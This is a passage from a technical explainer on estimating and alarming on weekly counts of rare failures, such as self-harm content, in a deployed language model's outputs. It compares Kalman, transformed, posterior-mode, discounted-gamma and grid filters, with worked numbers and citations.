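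Factory control charts have the same weakness. Luo (2011), in *Improved c Control Charts based on Tolerance Intervals*, calculated false-alarm rates for charts with upper and lower limits and a nominal rate of 0.27%. For groups of 20 inspected items, the three-sigma chart's false-alarm rate stayed below about 0.6% when the inspector knew the defect rate. It reached about 6% at the lowest defect rates when the limits came from an earlier group's count.

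On the lower side, the normal approximation errs in the opposite direction. The limit λ − 3√λ is negative when λ is below 9, so no count can signal an improvement. At an expected count of 10, only a week with no incidents falls below the limit, and the probability of such a week is 0.005%, far below the nominal 0.135%.

### Fractional limits and whole incidents

Incidents come in whole numbers, but a normal distribution is continuous, so its limits can fall anywhere between them. As a result, halving the expected count can make false alarms about ten times as frequent. At an expected count of 0.1, the three-sigma limit is 1.05, so it takes two incidents to exceed it, and the chance of two or more is 0.47%. At an expected count of 0.05, the limit is 0.72, so a single incident exceeds it, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%.

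A single incident is enough to trigger an alarm once λ + 3√λ falls below one, which happens at an expected count of 0.092. The false-alarm rate jumps from 0.4% just above this threshold to 8.8% just below it. The filter's uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 0.086, and the estimate for the rarest failure crosses it in ordinary use. Three weeks without an incident, which have a 74% chance, lower the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.08. The next incident then triggers an alarm, although the model has not changed.

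Using the exact Poisson distribution would solve only part of this problem. At an expected count of 0.1, the false-alarm rate is 9.5% for an alarm at one incident, 0.47% at two and 0.015% at three, so no threshold gives 0.135%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that every method without deliberate randomisation has such jumps. With the exact distribution, the developer can at least calculate the false-alarm rate for each threshold.

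### Transforming the counts first

An old remedy is to transform the counts so that their variance no longer depends on the rate, and run an ordinary Kalman filter on the transformed values. If y has variance λ, a smooth function g(y) has a variance of about g′(λ)²λ. This equals one at every rate if g′(λ) = 1/√λ, which gives g(y) = 2√y.

The statistician Francis Anscombe improved on this in 1948 by adding a constant c to the count. As *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson or Poisson-Gaussian Noise* (2017) sets out, the variance is

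Var(√(y + c)) = 1/4 + (3 − 8c)/(32λ) + terms of order 1/λ².

Choosing c = 3/8 removes the middle term, so 2√(y + 3/8) has a variance very close to one when λ is large. The remaining terms are negligible at an expected count of 125 but large near zero, where the expansion no longer approximates the variance.

The other common choice is log(y + ½), where the ½ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Its variance is about 1/λ, so R still depends on the rate, but it suits a model whose state is the log rate. In the running example, the log rate drifts equally fast at every level, so the drift variance q is constant. On the square-root scale, R is constant but q depends on the rate, because a 20% change in λ moves 2√λ by about 0.2√λ.

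The exact Poisson distribution shows how well each transformation works. The last two columns give the average of the transformed counts over many weeks at a constant rate, converted back to a count.

| Expected count | Variance of 2√(y + 3/8) (theory: 1) | Variance of log(y + ½) (theory: 1/λ) | Square-root average, converted back | Log average, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.00 | 0.008 (0.008) | 124.8 | 125.0 |
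| 2 | 0.92 | 0.47 (0.5) | 1.77 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 (10) | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Both transformations do fairly well at an expected count of two. The square-root estimate is 12% too low at that count because squaring an average loses the variance of the values that went into it. The loss is a quarter of the variance in the second column. At large counts the developer can correct it by adding 0.25, but at an expected count of 0.1 that would raise the estimate from 0.07 to 0.32. The log estimate at 0.1 settles at more than five times the true count, and the actual variance of the log-transformed counts is about 90 times smaller than the R of 10 that a filter would use.

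A cleverer function could not repair this. When λ is small, almost every count is zero or one, so the variance of any transformed count is approximately

λ(1 − λ) [g(1) − g(0)]².

Once the developer has chosen g, the squared difference is fixed, so the variance falls in proportion to λ. Keeping the variance constant would require a function that changes with the unknown rate. *Why you cannot transform your way out of trouble for small counts* (Warton, 2018) proved the result for a broad class of increasing functions, with a few pathological exceptions. Warton's rule of thumb is that transformation cannot be expected to stabilise the variance if many predicted counts are below one. *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber, 2023) found that, in gene-activity data, the variance after such a transformation was practically zero for genes with a mean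 count below 0.1.

The square root also makes alarms too insensitive at small counts, because it overcorrects the skewness. On Anscombe's scale, a three-sigma alarm needs 161 incidents when the expected count is 125, which gives a reasonable false-alarm probability of 0.11%. At an expected count of two, it needs nine incidents (0.02%). At 0.1 it needs five, which has a probability of less than one in ten million, so the alarm is effectively off. King and Kowal object more generally that a normal filter fitted to transformed counts still doesn't account for the data being whole numbers.

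The best evidence for transformations also comes from Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber. In their benchmarks, adding a small constant to the counts, taking the logarithm and then applying a standard dimension-reduction method worked as well as more sophisticated methods or better. But the benchmarks measured how well each method identified similar cells using many genes at once. Errors in the distribution of a single gene's count can average out across many genes, whereas an incident alarm depends on the distribution of a single count.

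Pooling counts before transforming them helps. *Source detection using a 3D sparse representation* (2009), a study of gamma-ray images, found Anscombe's transformation reliable for mean counts of about 10 or more. A version that first averaged neighbouring pixels worked down to about 0.1 per pixel. A developer can pool weeks in the same way, but would need five weeks to expect ten self-harm incidents and about two years to expect ten of the rarest failure. A developer could instead keep the raw counts and carry their unequal variances through the calculation, as Duhme, Schiefelbein and colleagues (2026) do in *BMND* for images with few photons.

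### Testing the rule of five

Textbooks often allow the normal approximation when the expected number of events is at least five, or at least ten. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from 11 popular textbooks and tested them by calculating coverage exactly. Coverage is the probability that the usual 95% interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains the true rate.

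For an event with probability 0.005, coverage falls from 94.5% in a sample of 591 to 79.2% in a sample of 592. When a sample contains one event, the interval ends at 1 + 1.96 = 2.96 events, and the expected count reaches 2.96 at a sample size of 592. From that size on, the interval misses the true value whenever the sample contains one event, which happens about 15% of the time. Coverage then recovers gradually until the expected count passes 4.8, the upper limit for two observed events, when coverage drops to 85%. It drops again at expected counts of 6.4, 7.9 and 9.4, to between 87% and 90%.

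A minimum of five expected events is therefore not enough. In large samples, coverage can fall to 87% above that threshold, and to 90.5% with a minimum of ten. Some textbooks apply the rule to the observed count instead. Brown and colleagues call that version useless because coverage describes a method over all possible samples. A developer who followed it in monitoring and used only the weeks with five or more incidents would discard the low counts and overestimate the rate.

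Brown and colleagues recommend several better intervals, including one that Wilson proposed in 1927. It contains every rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard errors of its expected value, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate, not from the observed one. A filter that takes R from its forecast applies the same principle. After a week with no incidents among 50,000 outputs, the usual interval shrinks to the single point zero, while Wilson's runs from zero to 7.7 per 100,000. The exact coverage of both for one week's count in the running example is as follows:

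| Expected count | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

For the rarest failure, the usual interval misses the true rate in every week without an incident. All three rows use the same sample of 50,000 outputs, so a large sample doesn't prevent this. Bowyer and colleagues' warning is about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, and in their simulations coverage at 100 questions was 92.5%, a fairly mild shortfall. But they drew the true accuracies uniformly from zero to one, so few were close to zero or one. For rare failures, the developer should look at the expected number of incidents, whatever the sample size.

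Wilson's interval also has low coverage at some expected counts. Just below 0.18, for example, coverage drops to 84% because a single incident produces an interval that excludes the true rate.

The relevant count depends on what the filter is used for. An interval for the current rate uses several weeks of data. When R equals the expected count λ, the settled estimate has variance Kλ, so it is as precise, in relative terms, as a single count with a mean of λ/K. That mean is 146 incidents for the most common failure, 8 for self-harm content and 1.6 for the rarest failure. An alarm on next week's count depends on that week alone, and the expected counts are then 125, 2 and 0.1. Self-harm content therefore meets the rule of five for the interval but not for the alarm.

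The table below shows what a developer can use at each expected weekly count, if R comes from the forecast and the rate drifts by 20% a week. The last column gives the probability that a three-sigma upper alarm fires when the rate is known and unchanged. The nominal probability is 0.135%.

| Expected count | Point estimate | 95% interval for the rate | Upper alarm tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Usable | Usable | 0.19%, adequate for most purposes |
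| 20 | Usable | Usable | 0.27%, twice nominal |
| 5 | Usable | Usable, with an upper limit slightly too low | 0.55%, four times nominal |
| 2 | Usable | Rough, and too narrow after a high count | 0.45%, or 1.4% if the filter has to estimate the rate |
| 0.1 | Usable as an average over about 16 weeks | Unusable, reaches below zero | Unusable: 0.47%, but 8.8% just below a count of 0.092 |
| 0.05 | Usable as an average over about 23 weeks | Unusable, reaches below zero | Unusable: 4.9%, 36 times nominal |

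## Fast filters that use the count distribution

Most of the Kalman filter's errors at small counts arise because it treats a Poisson count as normally distributed. A filter can use the Poisson likelihood and still store only two numbers from week to week if its distribution for the rate has a convenient form. One option is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the rate, which requires an approximation every week. Another is a gamma distribution for the rate itself, which makes the update exact but implies an odd model of how the rate changes over time.

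### The peak of the log-rate distribution

Let x be the logarithm of the expected weekly count, so that λ = eˣ. (It differs from the log failure rate only by the constant log n.) Any interval for x becomes an interval of positive values for λ, so the impossible negative limits disappear. The prediction step is the same as in the Kalman filter and gives x a normal distribution with mean m⁻ and variance P⁻. Bayes' rule multiplies that curve by the Poisson likelihood, and the logarithm of the product, up to a constant, is

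ℓ(x) = yx − eˣ − (x − m⁻)² / (2P⁻).

The term eˣ means that the result is no longer normal. But the second derivative, −eˣ − 1/P⁻, is negative everywhere, so the curve has exactly one peak. The filter replaces the curve with a normal one that has the same peak and the same curvature there, a device known as the Laplace approximation. Setting the first derivative to zero gives the new mean, and the curvature gives the new variance:

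x̂ = m⁻ + P⁻(y − e^x̂)

P = 1 / (1/P⁻ + e^x̂)

The first equation has x̂ on both sides, so the filter solves it by Newton's method. Starting from x = m⁻, it repeats the step

x ← x + [y − eˣ − (x − m⁻)/P⁻] / (1/P⁻ + eˣ)

until x stops changing. Ludwig Fahrmeir published a filter of this kind in 1992 for states with many components, and statisticians call it a posterior-mode filter.

For self-harm content in the running example, the Kalman formula with q = 0.04 and R = 1/λ = 0.5 settles at a log-scale variance of 0.163. With that variance and a prior median of two incidents a week, the peak moves to 1.55 after a week with no incidents and to 3.17 after a week with six. The standard deviation of the log rate is 0.36 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the stated uncertainty now depends on the count.

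After six incidents, the filter's 95% interval for λ is 1.7 to 6.0, while numerical integration of the exact curve gives 1.6 to 5.8. The chance that λ lies above the filter's upper limit is 1.8%, slightly less than the intended 2.5%. In the earlier gamma example, the Kalman filter's error was larger and in the more dangerous direction, because the rate had a 7% chance of being above the upper limit.

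With a binomial likelihood, the developer tracks the logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and replaces eˣ with nθ in the slope and with nθ(1 − θ) in the curvature. At four failures per 100,000 outputs, this gives practically the same results as the version with eˣ. The binomial version is worth using when failures are common, as in a test set of hostile prompts where a tenth of the outputs fail.

The method is still in use. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2025), in *State—Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks*, applied it to monthly burglaries in 552 Chicago neighbourhoods, but did not determine how far its approximation lies from the true posterior in their model. They also found a problem with extending the model so that last week's count affects this week's log rate. If the raw count has a positive coefficient, the mean forecast is infinite from three periods ahead onward. In their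 simulations, the mean forecast for the whole city three and four months ahead was between 10⁸ and 10¹² burglaries, while the median stayed near 500. The random-walk model has no such feedback, and its mean forecast is finite at every horizon.

### Why one step is not enough

A cheaper filter takes a single Newton step and stops. Santitissadeekorn, Lloyd and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate filtering of conditional intensity process for Poisson count data*, derived such a method and named it the extended Poisson-Kalman filter. They expand the logarithm of the posterior to second order around the predicted state and read off a new mean and variance. For a log rate with predicted count λ⁻ = e^(m⁻), their formulas reduce to

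m = m⁻ + (y − λ⁻) / (1/P⁻ + λ⁻)

P = 1 / (1/P⁻ + λ⁻)

At ordinary counts, the shortcut's estimate is close to the true peak. It gives 1.56 after no incidents and 3.27 after six, compared with true peaks of 1.55 and 3.17. But after 20 incidents it gives 18.3, when the peak is at 10.1. Three further Newton steps give 11.2, 10.12 and 10.08, so the full solution takes three more lines of arithmetic.

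The single step overshoots because it is linear in the count on the log scale, and therefore exponential on the original scale. Each additional incident multiplies the estimate by 1.13. From 22 incidents upwards, the estimate is higher than the count, although it should lie between the count and the prior's centre of two. A vague prior makes the overshoot much larger. If the log variance is 1, as it might be in the first week of a new deployment, 20 incidents push the single-step estimate to 807, while the true peak is at 17.8. The formula then lowers the estimate by at most a factor of 2.7 a week. After five more weeks with two incidents each, the estimate would still be about 15.

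With a single step, the variance also no longer depends on the count. On the log scale, P is 0.123 whether the week had no incidents or twenty.

*Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* contains the best evidence on how such filters behave over thousands of steps. Its "implicit" filter solves the peak equation above with a fixed number in place of P⁻, and its "explicit" filter takes one gradient step from the predicted value. The simulations used 1,000 series of 10,000 Poisson counts with a drifting log mean. The filters were tuned on the first 1,000 counts of each series and tested on the rest.

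| Standard deviation of the drift per step | Mean squared error, implicit | Mean squared error, explicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| 0.30 | 0.408 | diverged |
| 0.60 | 1.74 | diverged |

The running example's drift of 0.2 lies between the first two rows. The explicit filter fails because the slope of the Poisson log-likelihood, y − eˣ, can become arbitrarily steep, so no fixed step size is safe at every rate. The extended Poisson-Kalman filter is less vulnerable to this problem because its step shrinks as the predicted count grows. The same fix works for both filters and adds almost no computation.

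### The extended filter against a particle filter

Santitissadeekorn and colleagues compared their filter with a particle filter, which represents the distribution of the state with many simulated values and approaches the exact answer as their number grows. The data contained about 500 events from a process whose rate starts at 200 per unit of time and decays exponentially at rate 0.4. Both filters had to estimate the starting level and the decay rate. The researchers divided the data into 50,000 short steps, so the expected count was only 0.1 in the first step and fell from there.

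Santitissadeekorn and colleagues compared the extended filter with a particle filter that used 50,000 particles and found that the means agreed very well. However, the particle filter's distribution was much wider for the decay rate, and it showed a positive correlation between the two parameters that was almost absent from the extended filter. In a second run the decay rate halved midway, and both filters followed the change quickly, but the extended filter's spread was again too small. A developer who relied on the extended filter would have had good estimates but overconfident intervals. The test could not reveal the overshoot, because with such short steps a count is nearly always zero or one.

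The choice of state also affects how the filter handles a step with no events. The paper states that such a step leaves the filter's covariance unchanged, which is true if the state is the expected count but not if it is the logarithm of that count. With the expected count λ as the state, a prior mean of 2 and a variance of 0.65, an empty week lowers the estimate to 1.35 and leaves the variance at 0.65. The exact values for a gamma prior, calculated earlier, are 1.51 and 0.37. An empty week is evidence about λ, so it should reduce the variance, and it does when the state is log λ.

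The filter fit Chicago crime data better than a model with fixed parameters. In 16 cells of a 100-cell grid, a goodness-of-fit test accepted the filtered model and rejected the fixed one, and in three cells it did the reverse. But when Santitissadeekorn and colleagues used the filter's estimates to choose cells for police patrols, they did no better than by using the historical frequency of crime in each cell.

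### The dynamic generalised linear model

Mike West, Jeff Harrison and Helio Migon had proposed a different approximation in 1985. Their dynamic generalised linear model stores only the mean and variance of the log rate, without assuming any shape for its distribution, and borrows a gamma distribution for the moment when the count arrives. Triantafyllopoulos (2013), in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting*, sets out the algorithm for the Poisson, the binomial and about ten other distributions. For a Poisson count it has three steps:

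1. Find the gamma distribution with shape a and rate b whose logarithm has mean m⁻ and variance P⁻.
2. Add the data: the shape becomes a + y and the rate becomes b + 1.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the logarithm of the new gamma variable, and pass them to the next week.

The logarithm of a gamma variable has mean ψ(a) − log b and variance ψ′(a), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For a prior median of 2 and a log variance of 0.163, the first step gives a = 6.62 and b = 3.06.

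Many implementations skip the numerical solution and use the shortcut a = 1/P⁻ and b = e^(−m⁻)/P⁻, which Triantafyllopoulos also gives. Combined with the exact functions in the third step, the shortcut lowers the self-harm estimate by about 6% in an average week, and later counts correct this only in part. (The series approximations that the paper prints for ψ and ψ′ have the wrong sign in their second terms, so a library function is safer.)

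For a binomial count, a beta distribution replaces the gamma and the logit replaces the logarithm. The algorithm also works when the log rate has several parts, such as a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. It first updates the log rate as a whole, then divides the change among the parts according to their covariances with the log rate. Triantafyllopoulos fitted a model with five such parts to 11 years of quarterly data, with only 25 trials in each quarter.

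The table compares the three approximations with numerical integration. Each entry is e raised to the mean of the log rate, for a normal prior on the log rate with median 2 and variance 0.163.

| Incidents in the week | Single step | Peak | Gamma matching | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |

A developer could use any of the filters in the first two rows. In the last row, the estimate from gamma matching is a third too low. The gamma and normal priors have the same mean and variance for the log rate, but they differ in the upper tail. At an expected count of ten, the gamma density of the log rate is several hundred times smaller than the normal density, so a count of 20 raises the gamma estimate much less.

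The "exact" figures assume that the log rate drifts in normally distributed steps. Nobody knows the true shape of the distribution's tail for a deployed model, and the last row shows how much the estimate depends on it when a count is extreme. After such a week, the developer should distrust the precise figure from any of these filters, and reading the 20 outputs is more useful.

### A gamma distribution with a discount factor

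If the filter keeps the gamma distribution from one week to the next, it never has to convert to logarithms and back. The difficulty is the prediction step, since normal drift destroys the gamma shape. The solution is to replace the drift with a rule that preserves it. Suppose that λ has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b after last week's count. For a discount factor δ between zero and one, the filter predicts and updates as follows:

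- Prediction: a⁻ = δa and b⁻ = δb
- Update: a = a⁻ + y and b = b⁻ + 1

The prediction step leaves the mean a/b unchanged and divides the variance a/b² by δ, so a week of drift makes the estimate less certain without moving it, as in a random walk. The update step is exact.

Repeating the two lines shows what the numbers stand for. Apart from the starting values,

aₜ = yₜ + δyₜ₋₁ + δ²yₜ₋₂ + …

bₜ = 1 + δ + δ² + …

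So a is a discounted total of the incidents, and b is a discounted number of weeks that settles at 1/(1 − δ). The estimate a/b is an exponentially weighted average with gain 1 − δ. To match the settled Kalman gains of the running example, the developer sets δ to 0.15 for the most common failure, 0.75 for self-harm content and 0.94 for the rarest failure. At 0.94, an incident loses half its weight in 11 weeks.

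The filter also treats a week with no incidents differently from a week with no data. If the developer samples 50,000 outputs and finds no incidents, b increases by one and the estimate falls. If the sampling pipeline breaks and no outputs arrive, the filter applies only the discount, which leaves the estimate unchanged but increases its variance.

R. L. Smith and J. E. Miller published a filter of this type for exponentially distributed data in 1986. Harvey and Fernandes developed the version for counts in *Time series models for count or qualitative observations* (1989). In his doctoral thesis, *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* (1990), Fernandes derived similar filters for several other distributions and showed that all their forecasts are exponentially weighted averages. His examples include the goals England scored against Scotland and purse snatchings in a Chicago neighbourhood.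 A normal model of the raw purse-snatching counts could produce negative forecasts, but Fernandes reports that a square-root transformation worked quite well on the same data, and he advises against always avoiding normal models.

### The drift that discounting implies

A discount factor looks like a mere device, but there is a law of motion behind it:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ · Bₜ / δ,

where Bₜ is a random number between zero and one with a beta distribution whose parameters are δa and (1 − δ)a. The average of Bₜ is δ, so on average the rate stays the same. But Bₜ cannot exceed one, so the rate can rise by no more than a factor of 1/δ in a week. That is 33% for self-harm content and only 6.5% for the rarest failure, while falls have no limit. A safety team worries about the opposite pattern, in which a rate jumps up overnight.

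Most users treat discounting as a forgetting rule, not as a literal description of the rate. Fernandes classes his filters as partially specified models. The estimate can still rise by more than the factor 1/δ in a week, because a high count also raises the estimate of what the rate was before. But it rises slowly. With δ = 0.75, a count of 20 raises the estimate from 2 to only 6.4, the same as with gamma matching.

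A fixed discount factor also keeps the gain fixed when the rate changes. If self-harm incidents rise from two a week to ten and the rate still drifts by 20% a week, the best gain under the Kalman formula is 0.46. The discount filter still uses 0.25, so it follows later changes too slowly. A posterior-mode filter adjusts its gain automatically because its variance equation includes the current rate.

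### Predicting the next count

Averaging the Poisson distribution over a gamma-distributed rate gives a negative binomial distribution for the next count:

P(y) = [Γ(a⁻ + y) / (Γ(a⁻) y!)] · (b⁻/(b⁻ + 1))^(a⁻) · (1/(b⁻ + 1))^y

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractional values. The mean of the count is μ = a⁻/b⁻ and its variance is μ + μ²/a⁻. The first term of the variance is Poisson noise and the second comes from uncertainty about the rate.

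The settled filter for the rarest failure has a⁻ = 1.53 and b⁻ = 15.3. It gives a 9.2% chance of at least one incident in the next week, 0.71% of at least two and 0.05% of at least three. Three or more incidents are over three times as likely as they would be if the developer knew the expected count was exactly 0.1.

The formula can also be used to choose the discount factor δ. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the observed counts yields the likelihood of δ, which Fernandes maximises. For a failure with a handful of incidents a year, that likelihood is nearly flat, so the counts barely distinguish one value of δ from another.

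### Half a year without an incident

The filters differ most during long runs of zeros, which are common when failures are rare. If the expected count is 0.1 a week, the chance of 26 empty weeks in a row is 7%, so a developer who tracks a dozen such categories should expect to see a run of this length.

During the run, the discounted total of incidents shrinks by 6% a week while the discounted number of weeks stays at 16, so the shape parameter a falls from 1.63 to 0.32. Once a is below one, the gamma density peaks at zero, and the filter puts more and more probability on failure rates close to zero. That conclusion is stronger than 26 weeks of data can support, even though the filter's memory covers only about 16 weeks.

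Triantafyllopoulos uses a common variant, power discounting, which raises the whole density to the power δ. For a gamma distribution, this gives the shape δa + 1 − δ instead of δa. The extra 1 − δ keeps a from falling below one in a run of zeros and makes the estimate settle at λ + 1 − δ instead of λ. For the rarest failure, the excess is 0.06 incidents a week, which makes the average estimate 60% too high.

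In the table, each filter starts from its settled state at a true expected count of 0.1, then receives 26 zeros followed by one incident. The upper limit is the value that λ exceeds with 5% probability according to the filter.

| Filter | Estimate after 26 zeros | Upper limit after 26 zeros | Estimate after the next incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted gamma | 0.019 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Gamma with power discounting | 0.081 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
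| Posterior mode of the log rate | 0.034 | 0.16 | 0.079 |

The discounted gamma filter's upper limit is below the true rate of 0.1. For a constant rate, the usual 95% upper limit from the 26 empty weeks alone would be 3/26, or 0.115. The posterior-mode filter's upper limit stays above the true rate because its uncertainty grows as the zeros accumulate. At a low rate, each empty week provides little information about the logarithm of the rate, while drift adds 0.04 to the variance every week.

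All three filters recover at the next incident, unlike a Kalman filter that sets R from the observed count. The posterior-mode filter is the safest of the three for a developer who reports upper limits on rare failures. Power discounting errs toward caution but overstates the rate in every ordinary week.

### A precedent in software testing

Long before language models, engineers had a similar problem when they tracked whether a program under test was becoming more reliable as programmers fixed its bugs. In *A Non-Gaussian Kalman Filter Model for Tracking Software Reliability*, Chen and Singpurwalla (1994) argued that models based on normal distributions may do poorly in many situations, and built a filter from gamma distributions instead. They drew on a family of distributions, described by John Bather in 1965, that keeps the same form after each prediction and update. They applied the filter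 to a well-known set of software failure data.

Chen and Singpurwalla's full model needed Gibbs sampling rather than a two-line recursion. Gibbs sampling is a simulation method that draws each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) later used their filter to decide when to stop testing a program and release it, a decision much like the one AI developers face before a deployment. The paper also obtained manageable formulas for the inference.

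The gamma update works for the gaps between failures as well as weekly counts. If incidents occur at a steady rate λ, the time to the next one is exponentially distributed, and observing a gap of length τ adds one to a and τ to b. For the rarest failure, the average gap is 500,000 sampled outputs, or ten weeks, so a developer could update the filter at each incident instead of entering about nine weekly counts of zero per incident.

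The analogy is limited because a deployed language model's failure rate can rise or fall with a new system prompt, a new group of users or a new jailbreak. Reliability growth models describe failures that become rarer as testing goes on, because each fixed bug stays fixed.

### What two numbers cannot express

Discounting can model little beyond a drifting level. King and Kowal point out that such multiplicative updates are hard to combine with seasonal patterns or explanatory variables. Fernandes includes both, but only as effects that stay fixed over time. King and Kowal also describe an extension to several series at once, but it loses the exact update and allows only positive correlations between the series. The log-rate filters can include any number of linked components, but their update is always approximate.

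King and Kowal's own model avoids the approximation in another way. It assumes that the counts are a hidden normal series rounded down to whole numbers, with every negative value becoming zero. The filtering distribution then has an exact formula, and the rounding can produce more zeros than a Poisson distribution would. However, the method requires simulation, and they use a particle filter to update as data arrive.

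Every distribution in this section has a single peak, which is a more serious limit for safety monitoring. In the earlier example, a new release had a 10% chance of having tripled the expected count from 2 to 6. After a week with six incidents, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 60%. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as this two-value distribution peaks at 3.5, a value that the developer has already ruled out. A normal curve for the log rate also has only one peak, and more Newton steps cannot add a second.

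## The grid filter

The fast filters in the previous section force the distribution of the failure rate into a fixed shape with one peak. A grid filter avoids this restriction by listing several hundred possible rates, storing a probability for each, and applying the prediction and update steps directly to that list. For a single failure rate, this takes a few milliseconds at most, and the developer can make the answer as close to exact as they want, provided that the model of drift and counting is right.

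Engineers call the grid filter the point-mass filter. *Lagrangian Grid-based Estimation of Nonlinear Systems with Invertible Dynamics* (Duník, Krejčí and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard version to work in the 1960s and to a 1971 paper by Bucy and Senne. Genshiro Kitagawa published a version for statistical time series in 1987 and called it the non-Gaussian filter. Computers then could rarely handle more than one hidden quantity this way. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (Kitagawa, 2026) argues that an ordinary desktop computer can now handle up to about four.

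### The algorithm

The developer chooses a lowest and a highest rate and places N points between them, evenly spaced on the log scale. Point i has log rate xᵢ, rate θᵢ = exp(xᵢ) and probability wᵢ. The probabilities sum to one.

The prediction step spreads each point's probability over its neighbours to allow for a week of drift:

w⁻ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ wⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a rate at point j this week will be at point i next week. These numbers form the transition matrix. For a random walk with drift variance q,

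Tᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / (2q)),

rescaled so that the probabilities of all moves from point j sum to one. The matrix is the same every week, so the developer computes it only once.

The update step multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new count y and divides by the total:

wᵢ = w⁻ᵢ P(y | θᵢ) / C, where C = Σᵢ w⁻ᵢ P(y | θᵢ)

The total C is the probability that the filter assigned to this count before updating on it. Computing the same sum for every possible y gives the whole predictive distribution.

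The estimated rate is the weighted average Σ wᵢθᵢ. To find the lower end of a 95% interval, the developer starts at the lowest rate in the list and adds the probabilities until they reach 2.5%. The probability that the rate exceeds a limit is the sum of the probabilities of all listed rates above that limit.

Once the rate can take only N values, the model is a hidden Markov model (*State Space Models*). Künsch (2013) notes in *Particle filters* that the two filtering steps are then exact. The only approximation is therefore replacing a continuous range of rates with separate points.

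At an expected count of 5,000, the Poisson probability of a week with no incidents is e^(−5000), which a computer rounds to zero. If this happens at every grid point that still has any probability, C is zero and the division fails. The filter can avoid this by computing the logarithm of each product and subtracting the largest logarithm from all of them before converting back.

### A grid for the running example

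The grid covers rates from 0.01 to 10,000 incidents per 100,000 outputs, which is six powers of ten, or 13.8 units on the natural log scale. A spacing of 0.02 gives 692 points, each about 2% higher than the one below. The log rate drifts with a standard deviation of 0.2 a week, which is ten times the grid spacing. The same grid works for all three failures.

The prediction step multiplies a 692 × 692 matrix by a list of 692 numbers, which takes about 479,000 multiplications. The update adds only about 700 more. In one of Kitagawa's tests, a desktop computer took 0.09 seconds to run 100 observations through an 800-point grid, or about a millisecond per observation.

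The computation can be shortened, though this is hardly necessary for one rate. The developer can leave out moves of more than five drift standard deviations because they are so improbable, which reduces the work to about 70,000 multiplications. A fast Fourier transform can also reduce the work, because the spread is the same at every point. *Tensor Train Discrete Grid-Based Filters* (Matoušek, Brandner and colleagues, 2025) uses one to reduce the number of operations from the order of N² to N log N.

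Changes in sampling are easy to handle because the grid points are rates, not expected counts. If the developer samples 30,000 outputs one week instead of 50,000, only n in the likelihood changes. In a week without a sample, the filter runs the prediction step and skips the update.

### A week with no incidents and a week with six

This example uses the self-harm category and its prior from the previous section. The log rate is normally distributed with a variance of 0.163, and the median expected count λ is 2. This prior is symmetric on the log scale, so the grid points near λ = 1 and λ = 4 start with equal probabilities.

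The Poisson probability of a week with no incidents is e^(−λ), or 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.018 at λ = 4. After such a week, the lower point is 20 times as probable as the higher one. The probability of six incidents is 0.0005 at λ = 1 and 0.104 at λ = 4, so after a week with six the higher point is about 200 times as probable as the lower one. Applying the same multiplication to every point gives these results:

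| | Before the count | After no incidents | After six incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of λ | 2.17 | 1.63 | 3.28 |
| Median of λ | 2.00 | 1.54 | 3.13 |
| 95% interval for λ | 0.91 to 4.4 | 0.75 to 3.1 | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| Probability that λ exceeds 4 | 4.3% | 0.3% | 22% |

The filter had given these counts probabilities of 15.5% and 2.5%.

Both distributions are lopsided. After six incidents, the upper limit is 2.7 above the median and the lower limit only 1.5 below it. A symmetric interval would understate how high the rate might be. A safety team is likely to use the last row, because it directly gives the probability that the failure rate has passed 8 per 100,000, twice its starting level.

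In an ordinary week, though, the grid filter improves little on the posterior-mode filter, whose interval after six incidents was 1.7 to 6.0. The grid is more useful when the distribution has an unusual shape. In the earlier example of a new release that may have tripled the expected count, a grid can hold 40% of the probability at 2 and 60% at 6. The transition matrix can also combine gradual drift with occasional large jumps.

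The grid filter also gives a reference answer for testing faster filters. Duník and colleagues stress that it produces the same estimates from the same data on every run and every computer, which safety-critical applications require. A filter based on random sampling gives slightly different estimates on each run unless the developer makes it reuse the same random numbers.

### Exact arithmetic needs a correct model

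Adding grid points does not correct a wrong likelihood. If incidents arrive in bursts and the developer uses the Poisson formula, the filter will treat six incidents from one burst as six independent pieces of evidence, and its interval will be too narrow. The developer has to replace the formula, which takes one line of code in a grid filter.

The binomial formula is more accurate than the Poisson at the top of the grid, where a tenth of all outputs fail. It takes no more computation, so a grid filter may as well use it throughout.

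The filter also needs a transition rule, whose drift variance q is as uncertain here as in the Kalman filter. After an extreme count, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the drift, as the previous section showed.

### How wide the range must be

Künsch warns that numerical methods of this kind are hard to use because the region holding most of the probability moves over time, and nobody knows in advance where it will go. Giraldo-Grueso, Popov and Zanetti (2025) similarly note, in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Point Mass Filtering with Applications to Terrain-Relative Navigation*, that badly placed points can misrepresent the distribution in navigation problems.

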